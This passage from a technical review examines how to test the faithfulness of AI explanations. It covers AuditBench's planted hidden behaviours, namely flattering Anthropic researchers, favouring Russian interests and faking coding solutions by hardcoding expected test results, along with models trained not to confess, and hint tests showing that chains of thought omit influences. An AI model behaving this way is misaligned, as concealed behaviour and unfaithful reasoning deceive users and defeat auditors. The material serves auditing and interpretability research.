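where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from faulty models and those from clean models. *D* is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, for which 50% is guessing. Low accuracy can mean that the explanations contain no evidence of the fault or that the classifier failed to find it, so the score is a minimum.

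| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map (Integrated Gradients) | 80%, 83%, 72% | 100%, 99.6%, 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 89%, 88%, 80% | 68%, 87%, 70% |
| Extracted concepts | 72%, 71%, 74% | 60%, 72%, 57% |

The classifier did better than guessing with every type of explanation. On 3dshapes, it was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps for images that had no planted signal and came from an unaffected class. A person looking at these maps sees nothing obviously wrong.

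Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures. They compared ideal heat maps, constructed to highlight exactly what they should, with maps of pure noise. The cause-for-concern score barely distinguished the two, at 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. The classifier's accuracy was 82% with the ideal maps and 51% with the noise.

That criticism seems right, but the reply does not solve the engineer's problem. The classifier learned from dozens of models with the same planted signal that it later had to detect. The signal was unknown in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier, but the classifier could learn it from the training examples. The experiment shows that explanations can carry traces of a fault, but not that anyone could recognise the traces of a fault they had not seen before.

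### When there is no clean model

Both sets of measures need a clean model for comparison, and the engineer with the arthritis model has none. Training another model on the same X-rays won't help much, because the new model will probably learn the tag too. Removing the tag from the data first would work, but only somebody who already suspected the tag would do it.

A classifier trained on a library of models with other faults would not need a clean version of the arthritis model, but it would work only if different faults left similar traces in the explanations. Cardozo and colleagues did not test this, because they trained and tested each classifier on a single kind of signal.

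For a language model, an earlier version of the same model can serve as the reference. Developers usually make a specialised model by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new data, and the earlier version is often still available. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of random web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), and translated the result into words. For one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

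They then gave the results to an investigating agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent described the aim in detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

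So a comparison can work without a certified clean model, but it finds only what changed between the two versions. It misses any bias the earlier version already had, because the subtraction cancels it out. Minder and colleagues also found that the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no readable traces. The method works best on models trained for one narrow purpose, which is how researchers usually plant faults.

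### Fourteen hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) moved from images to conversation and tested many more faults and tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everybody else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

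The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two strengths of training not to confess. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model, which was given the answer, judged whether any guess was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, or 896 runs in all.

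| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Varied prompts, continued by the model as plain text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts, with the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts, with the opening of the model's reply supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
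| Replies altered by "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the investigator received all the answers. The techniques alone gave no improvement over chat. Most of the benefit therefore came from covering more inputs with these prompts, rather than from any explanation of the model.

Five tools worked on the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features with readable labels. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words that the model is leaning towards. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Two steering tools add a fixed pattern to the activations and return the altered reply next to the normal one. The average effect of these five tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model:

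| Behaviour learned from | Training not to confess | Average change compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the overall average effect is close to zero, but the tools differed. Honesty steering did harm throughout, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little, and activation oracles beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

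The gain in the first row may also be somewhat overstated. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the tools on 12 models, all with the weaker training, and six of them are from the group where the activation tools did best. Their main example of success with sparse autoencoders is one of those six, a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation. Chat alone revealed this in one of 16 runs. Adding sparse autoencoders raised that to eight by bringing up features related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the varied-prompt tools, which need no access to the activations, revealed it in 15.

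None of the activation tools helped on the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The tool that has the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages in which the user said they worked at Anthropic.

### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Before running the full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and immediately made ten guesses about the behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether pieces of the output were strong evidence of it. Several tools that did well in these tests did not improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three explanations for it.

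The investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it could. In the models trained on documents, this technique reliably exposed some behaviours when a second model supplied the prompts, but the investigator found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs when it had to write its own.

Sometimes the tool misled the investigator, much as a heat map can by highlighting an irrelevant tag. Investigators who read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those who had only chat. In half of those runs, they asked about ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which was not one of the planted behaviours. Under honesty steering, models often falsely confessed to bad behaviour, and the investigator followed up those confessions.

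Sometimes the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for faked solutions. Guessing a behaviour from the evidence is much harder than recognising the evidence when you already know the behaviour.

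For this reason, a low success rate is not good evidence that a tool's output is unfaithful. The programming features apparently described what was active in the model fairly well. The result is closer to what Cardozo and colleagues found with heat maps, which contained evidence that readers could not use. A more capable investigator might close some of the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was not a strong model by 2025 standards.

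The success rates also don't account for false alarms. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the investigator never has to decide whether anything is wrong, and nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. A bank auditing its loan model would have to check all ten guesses, and the model might have no serious fault. The image study was a stricter test in this respect because it included models without a planted fault.

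### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Researchers call a model with a planted fault a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The comparison is useful only if a planted fault resembles one that arises by accident during ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues argue that when all of the fine-tuning data concern one subject, the model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject even while it processes unrelated text. They tested this by replacing the relevant part of the activations with that of the model before fine-tuning. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried. In two of the three, it also made predictions on general text better, as one would expect if the model had overfitted. A bias that a lender's model picked up from millions of varied documents would probably leave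 a fainter trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their own models may be unusually easy to audit for this reason.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated web text into the training data removed most of the traces. Even one unrelated passage for every ten training documents made a clear difference. With equal amounts of each, the investigating agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim. But the mixing also made one of the three models learn the planted facts less well.

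Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against mixing in chat data as a routine remedy. They planted three biases in a medical model: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Their models had almost no readable traces before chat data was added, and adding it made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues tested web text rather than chat data, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Still, the near absence of traces in Wang and colleagues' models suggests that narrow training does not always leave the traces that Minder and colleagues found.

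Wang and colleagues also argue that planting a fault can damage a model in ways that make the fault *harder* to find. They took 80 small models from an existing collection, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained them by a gentler method. The logit lens tended to become more helpful on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues summarise that paper as finding that results about interpretability tools depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained.

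Their audits of the medical models also gave mixed results. Across 163 models, all three activation tools helped the investigator find the racial bias, but steering made the investigator worse at finding the age bias. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so the loss of knowledge or chat ability may not cause the difference.

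A tool's success rate on planted faults can't be converted into a success rate on natural ones by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Narrow training can leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find, but damage from training may hide it, and nobody knows which effect is larger for a given model. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the success rate on planted faults is an upper limit on the rate for natural ones.

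### Problems with the answer key

A planted fault provides a known right answer only if it changes the model's behaviour, so researchers have to check that it does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked smaller AuditBench models against two conditions set in advance. Each model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Only seven of the 13 models passed.

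Sheshadri and colleagues had found that every behaviour was stronger than in the untrained model, but that is a weaker condition. If a behaviour seldom occurs, an investigator may fail to find it even with a good tool. The stricter check doesn't apply directly to the success rates above, which come from the larger Llama models.

Fourteen behaviours are many more than three image signals, but the designers still chose them, and all 896 runs of each configuration involve the same 14. If these were a random sample of everything that can go wrong with a language model, and a tool found all of them every time, up to 19% of fault types could still escape the tool, with 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. But the 14 are behaviours that AI safety researchers worry about and know how to plant, not a random sample, so the 19% limit can't be assumed to cover faults such as the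 bias towards formal writing that Arcuschin and colleagues found without planting anything.

A judge decides whether a guess is right by comparing it with a description of the planted behaviour. No such description exists outside the experiment, so an investigator who reports that a loan model favours formal writing has to show that it does, and someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Planted-fault tests skip both steps, and they count a correct report of any other fault as a miss. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, since they did not remove the oddities that Llama had before they started.

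Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in their models that they had not meant to plant. They used a language model to scan 11,060 investigation records for behaviour unrelated to the planted one. In about a fifth of the records they sampled for a closer check, the model under investigation had continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these records came from models with the stronger training not to confess.

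No answer key contained this fault, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to confirm it in other ways. They traced it to an error in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged as containing an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and those remaining were false positives. The scan had also flagged other odd behaviours, but these appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new responses, and the researchers could not confirm that they were real.

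## Tests that move explanations to new inputs

A tester who has no planted fault or answer key can still change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Some tests remove part of an input the model has already handled, while others introduce kinds of input that were not used to build the explanation.

### Deletion tests

When testers remove an explanation's top-ranked words from a text to see whether the output changes, they often replace the words instead of deleting them, to keep the sentence grammatical. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) uses the marker "REDACTED", so "I hate waking up early" becomes "I REDACTED waking up early".

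Suppose a model gives these (invented) scores for the label "negative":

| Input | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| I hate waking up early | 0.95 | |
| I REDACTED waking up early | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| I hate waking REDACTED early | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Overwriting "hate" with the marker lowers the score by 0.40, and overwriting "up", which carries no sentiment, lowers it by 0.25. The marker itself, which the model has rarely processed in the middle of a sentence like this, probably causes most of the second drop and some of the first. We could subtract 0.25 from 0.40 and attribute the remaining 0.15 to "hate", but this assumes that the marker has the same effect everywhere, and a missing verb may affect the score more than a missing "up".

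The marker can also hide a word's real effect. If the model has learned that people redact obscenities, the marker may raise the score for "negative", offsetting the loss of "hate" and making that word look unimportant. The test therefore measures both the loss of the word and the effect of an odd input. The input becomes odder as the tester overwrites more words. An explanation method can score well by picking words whose removal disrupts the model's output, even if the model hardly used them in the original sentence.

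ROAR retrains the model on inputs with features deleted, so such inputs are no longer outside its training data. However, each combination of explanation method and share of deleted features requires its own training run. Comparing five methods at five shares, with five runs of each combination to average out random variation, takes 125 runs, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

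The new model may also solve the task differently. Suppose a lender's model relies only on debt, although missed payments would predict the same decisions almost as well. An explanation correctly names debt, so ROAR deletes it. The new model learns to use missed payments instead, accuracy barely falls, and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much the deleted features add to what the rest of the input reveals about the answer, not how much the original model used them.

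The correction by Cai and colleagues has the same drawback, because it still trains a new model. ROAD, which Yao Rong and colleagues published in 2022, avoids retraining by filling each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, so that the altered image looks more ordinary. Andreas Madsen and colleagues later proposed fine-tuning language models on text with randomly masked words, so that masked text is no longer unusual input. The tested model is then the same one people use, but only if the developer does this fine-tuning before release.

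### Simplified models of bracket matching and code

Even a perfect deletion test only covers inputs the tester already has, with parts removed. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, gave an early and clear demonstration of what can happen on different inputs. They made surrogate models by simplifying small transformers in ways that researchers commonly use to understand them, then compared each surrogate with the original on familiar and new inputs.

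The main task was to close brackets correctly. The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model has two layers, and its second layer finds the bracket that needs closing. It does this with an attention head, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with one for each earlier position (the keys) and gives most weight to the closest matches. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways:

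- Dimension reduction keeps only the strongest directions in the keys and queries, measured on 1,000 training sequences.
- Clustering replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest cluster, also measured on training sequences.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the single best match.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Dimension reduction and clustering | One-hot attention |
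|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly perfect | Less accurate than the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Less accurate than the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Four of the 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's predictions on familiar patterns, but on new patterns the four-dimension version made mistakes that the original did not. Relying on it would lead someone to underestimate the model, while relying on one-hot attention would lead them to overestimate how well the model handles deep nesting.

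The simplified versions often pick a bracket two levels away from the right one because they preserve whether the nesting depth is odd or even but represent the exact depth less precisely. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries encodes the odd-even distinction, while the exact depth depends partly on weaker directions.

The result for new patterns owes less to distribution shift than it seems to. The sequences with familiar patterns were all short, at most 30 symbols, because long patterns almost never repeat. Friedman and colleagues also drew a fresh random sample from the training distribution. Nearly all of its sequences had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long sequences with new patterns. An ordinary random sample would therefore have exposed the gap, which was hidden by testing on short, familiar sequences. Deeper nesting is a real distribution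 shift, because the training data contained no sequences nested that deeply.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on about 200,000 Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases the original model got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages (p ≤ 0.005).

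The largest gap came from a head that helps the model copy words from earlier in the function. With this head reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the two versions agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in an unseen language. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, perhaps because the model can predict these from the nearest few characters.

Java functions with deeper nesting produced no visible gap, possibly because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. In a third task, models translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Using a known verb in new combinations produced no gap, and sequences longer than those in training produced a small one.

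Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to the new inputs as well would help close the gaps in some cases. But they point out that a feature can be important on new inputs and still be weak in the activations, so a method that keeps only the strongest directions would drop it again.

### Dictionaries of features under shift

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in two larger language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. The explainers are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has its own direction in the activations, and these directions together form the autoencoder's dictionary. A transcoder also has a dictionary, but it uses its features to rebuild an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

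The dictionary comes from familiar text. To measure how the activations change on other text, Lim and colleagues use second moments. For every pair of dimensions, they multiply the two activations and average the product over the text. The resulting table shows the directions in which the activations are strongest. In their main measurements, they compare the top 64 directions with the 64 main directions of the dictionary, and they call the distance between the two sets the *faithfulness gap*. The name is too strong, because the gap measures whether the directions line up and not whether the explanation describes what drives the model's behaviour.

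Lim and colleagues prove that

movement of the top directions ≤ (2/γ) × change in the second moments,

where γ is the difference in strength between the 64th and 65th directions on familiar text. If those two are almost equally strong, a small change can swap them, so the bound is loose. If γ is large, the top 64 directions can't move far unless the second moments change a lot.

The bound can overstate how far the top directions move. If every activation doubled, the second moments would quadruple, but the top directions would not change. The bound also covers only the model's own directions. A dictionary that fits poorly even on familiar text has a gap that adds to any the shift causes.

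Lim and colleagues tested three kinds of shift: temporal (web text from after the model's training data), domain (company financial filings) and adversarial (prompts designed to make models state falsehoods). The table shows the results for the transcoders, with the gaps converted to percentage overlap. The deletion score is the fall in the model's score for the next token when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by the fall when all features are removed.

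| Model | Measure | Familiar text | Temporal | Domain | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Overlap | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 Small | Deletion score | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Overlap | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Deletion score | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |

Temporal shift reduced the overlap least in both models. Domain and adversarial shift reduced it much more, though which of the two had the larger effect differed between the models. The sparse autoencoders showed the same pattern but started lower, with an overlap of 26% and 23% on familiar text and 4–6% under domain and adversarial shift. Random directions would overlap by about 8% in GPT-2 Small and 3% in Pythia-1.4B. However, each kind of shift was represented by a single dataset, so the results rank only those three datasets. The temporal dataset is general web text,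 like much of the training data, and this similarity may affect the overlap more than the text's date does.

The deletion scores don't follow the overlap. Lim and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful under shift, but the transcoder's deletion score was lower than on familiar text in only one of the six cases, GPT-2 Small under adversarial shift. It rose in every Pythia-1.4B case. The score is also hard to interpret. A value above 1 means removing 32 features lowered the token's score more than removing all of them. This can happen if the remaining features lower the token's score, or if the partly emptied activations are as unusual for the model as a sentence full of markers.

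Lim and colleagues propose a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the new top directions and refits it on about 2,000 activations from the new text. For GPT-2 Small under adversarial shift, this raised the deletion score from 0.737 to 0.963. Rotation alone closed the alignment gap completely but lowered the score to 0.44. The full repair also raised the score on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109, so aligning the directions can't be the whole reason for the improvement. On a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The repair also requires a sample of the new text, so it can't prepare an explainer for a shift nobody has noticed.

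### Training models to explain themselves

Instead of repairing an explainer for each new kind of input, a developer could train the model to give faithful explanations and hope that the skill carries over. Doi and colleagues tested this on two versions of Tulu 2, an open language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and sort news headlines by topic. The model explained each answer in one of three styles:

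- Attribution: name the most important word.
- Redaction: rewrite the input with that word overwritten.
- Counterfactual: edit one word so that the answer changes.

An explanation counted as faithful if the model gave a different answer when it saw the altered input in a separate session. To build training examples, Doi and colleagues overwrote each word in turn and chose the one that, when overwritten, most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They trained the model on 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples to preserve its other abilities.

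For the larger model on tweets, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. A few other combinations of model, task and style got worse. Even the constructed training examples changed the answer in only 30% of cases, because often no single word is decisive. With two possible answers, that is roughly the highest score a one-word attribution could reach, so the low attribution scores don't mean that most of the trained model's attributions name the wrong word.

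The improvement carried over to unseen tasks mainly for attribution. Training on attributions for tweets raised the attribution score by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence task and 4.4 points on news topics, about half the gain from training on those tasks directly. Redaction and counterfactual explanations mostly did not improve on unseen tasks. Attribution was also the only style in which the trained model did consistently better whether it named one word or several.

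Models trained only on attributions for tweets also became better at writing counterfactual tweets, which contain ordinary words and no REDACTED marker. They must therefore have learned something about which words affect their answers, at least for tweets. Better scores on the attribution test alone wouldn't establish this, because the test and the training examples both use the marker, and the models may have learned only which words the marker disturbs most. All three tasks ask for a label on a short text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the skill would extend to a loan decision based on a long application.

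### Testing the detectors

A developer may also want to check a model's stated reasoning automatically. A faithfulness detector is a classifier that judges whether a chain of thought really produced the answer. Researchers train detectors on particular models and tasks, so the detectors face the same problem with new inputs as the explanations they check. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, set two requirements for a good detector:

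- Invariance: if a change to the reasoning leaves its faithfulness the same, the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity: if a change makes faithful reasoning unfaithful, or the reverse, the verdict changes accordingly.

A faithfulness detector should keep its verdict when a change preserves faithfulness and revise it when a change alters faithfulness. Testing only the first is not enough, because a detector that labels everything faithful would pass. Mohammad and colleagues produced 14,996 chains of thought from 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning. Changes meant to preserve faithfulness included paraphrasing, reordering the steps and translating between English and Turkish. Changes meant to alter it included inserting a cue that settles the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, much as hint tests do.

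They compared five existing approaches with their own detector, also called SIFT, which follows the model's activations throughout the reasoning. Accuracy here is the probability that the detector scores a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how much of the instability also appears when researchers retrain the detector and change only the random seed.

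| What the detector uses | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, other language | Verdicts that wrongly changed | Share due to random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of inserted cues | 0.82 | 0.59 | 31% | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.57 | 28% | 30% |
| Final-layer activations | 0.79 | 0.62 | 25% | 30% |
| Behaviour and activations combined | 0.78 | 0.60 | 27% | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.48 | 28% | 82% |
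| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10% | 27% |

Every detector was less accurate in another language, and the accuracy of the one that did best on familiar reasoning fell by 0.28. Accuracy also fell on new subjects and new models, though usually by less. SIFT lost the least accuracy and changed its verdict least often.

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the instability comes from random seeds and that distribution shift is secondary. Their figures support this for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, changes to the reasoning account for about 70% of the instability. Averaging several copies of a detector, as they recommend, is still sensible, but it would leave most of the instability in place.

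SIFT's lead is also doubtful. It abstains on 51% of cases. Mohammad and colleagues define the combined score as a detector's performance multiplied by the share of cases it judges, so SIFT's score can't exceed 0.49. But they report 0.72. Four of the five existing detectors, which judge every case, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When SIFT and an average of several copies of a simpler detector both judged 70% of cases, they scored 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

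There is less evidence on sensitivity than on invariance. Mohammad and colleagues tested three kinds of change meant to alter faithfulness, but for two of them they had only three pairs of examples each. Some of the changes meant to preserve faithfulness are also debatable. One switches to a different family of models, which may reach the same answer in a different way. Human reviewers checked that the faithfulness labels stayed the same, but Mohammad and colleagues accept that the underlying computation could still have changed.

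### Shifts that nobody chose

An explanation that holds up under one shift may fail under another, and the same kind of shift can matter in one task but not in another. One-hot attention matched the bracket model on new patterns of every length but failed on deeper nesting. In the code models, deeper nesting did no harm, but new programming languages did.

Testing more shifts helps, but testers can't use the rule of three to infer from a run of passes the maximum share of future shifts that will cause trouble. The rule requires a random sample of the shifts users will meet, and testers choose shifts they can think of and have data for. They may not think of a change such as the lender's new branch.

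Mohammad and colleagues prove a related limit for detectors that use only a model's responses to a fixed set of changes. If a faithful and an unfaithful process respond identically to every change in the set, the detector must give both the same verdict. This follows directly from the definitions, but it means more data from the same changes can't separate the two processes. Only a different kind of change, or examining the model's internals, could do so.

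Testers can detect a shift they didn't predict by computing second moments from unlabelled inputs. A lender, for example, could compare this month's applications with the ones used for testing and investigate when their second moments diverge. Results from Lim and colleagues suggest that this check would be imprecise. It would have flagged financial filings for GPT-2 Small, even though the transcoder's deletion score was no worse there than on familiar text. It could also miss shifts that matter, because two sets of inputs can have the same second moments and still differ in ways that make an explanation wrong.

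## Studies of stated reasoning, from inserted hints to natural inputs

A language model that writes out its reasoning gives an explanation with every answer, even for inputs that no tester anticipated. To find out whether the explanation leaves something out, a tester needs to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. Some researchers insert an influence, and others look for influences already present in ordinary inputs.

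### How the hint test works

A *hint test* inserts a cue into the prompt and checks whether the model reports using it. The design dates to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, summarised in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

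Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a common form of the test:

1. The model reasons through a multiple-choice question and answers it.
2. The tester picks one of the other options at random and adds a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is the answer.
3. The model reasons and answers again.
4. The tester keeps only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
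5. A second language model reads the new reasoning and judges whether it mentions the hint.

The hint resembles a planted fault, but it is in the input, so testers can use it on the same model the public uses. The unfaithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also hid hints in the question's metadata and marked the suggested option with black squares. For three small open models, the rate was at least 80% for every kind of hint and close to 100% for metadata and black squares.

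Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, acknowledge hints more often. Barez and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. The 20-point gap between the DeepSeek-R1 results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the hints a tester chooses.

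Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found the same dependence in models that accept images. They asked models which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera and added cues such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned written cues more often than visual ones. In their tests of text-only models, reasoning models rarely mentioned that the order of the options had influenced them. A test whose only hint is a professor's opinion will therefore tend to overstate how often a model mentions subtler influences.

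### When models stop following hints

One objection to the hint test is that newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to judge. Suppose a hint sways a model on 400 of 1,000 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint in half of those cases. The 95% confidence interval for the mention rate is about 45% to 55%. If the hint sways the model on only 40 questions, with the same mention rate, the interval widens to about 34% to 66%.

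Accidental switches also matter more. Any added sentence can change some answers. If an irrelevant sentence changes the answer to 6% of 1,000 four-option questions, about 20 of the new answers will match the hinted option by chance. Those 20 would be 5% of 400 switches but half of 40, and in those cases the model has no influence from the hint to report.

The evidence that newer models resist hints is indirect. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between questions where the hint favours the right answer and questions where it favours a wrong one. This gap was smaller for models trained by reinforcement learning than for the others, but the study compared kinds of training, not older and newer models. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, explanations from those with larger gaps mentioned the hint somewhat more often. A model that is only slightly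 influenced by hints may therefore seem less candid than one that is strongly influenced.

### Whether reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint

Zaman and Srivastava make a more fundamental objection, which they support with three kinds of evidence. They argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it compresses a large, distributed computation into a few sentences.

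They first applied two other tests to chains that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole chain with three dots, and the chain counts as faithful if the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and the chain counts as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without writing out its reasoning. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed chains passed the first test, and up to 60% did for Llama 3.2 3B. Of that model's chains that could be given the second test, at least half passed. A small Gemma model, by contrast, did better on the first test than the second.

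Both tests show whether the written steps matter to the answer, but not whether something else mattered too. The loan model's remarks about debt could pass both tests even if religion had tipped the decision. The second test is also easy to pass, because only one step has to change the answer when forgotten. If forgetting each step had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer for unrelated reasons, a ten-step chain would pass about 52% of the time.

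For their second kind of evidence, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains per question. Their measure, faithful@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. If *n* chains switched to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint,

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With the professor hint, the small Gemma model reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%.

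Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that many chains leave out the hint because they lack room. But they sampled more chains without making them longer, and the measure rises with *k* whenever some chains mention the hint. If 10 of 100 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%, although the other 90 chains still omit it and a user normally reads only one chain.

They reply that if mentions were random, the measure would rise similarly for every kind of hint, but it stayed nearly flat for metadata and black squares in the small models. A difference in starting rates could explain this. If only one chain in 1,000 mentions the hint, a set of 16 attempts will include a mention only 1.6% of the time.

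The third kind of evidence separates the effect of the hint itself from the effect of the reasoning written under its influence. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 40% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint present | 35% |

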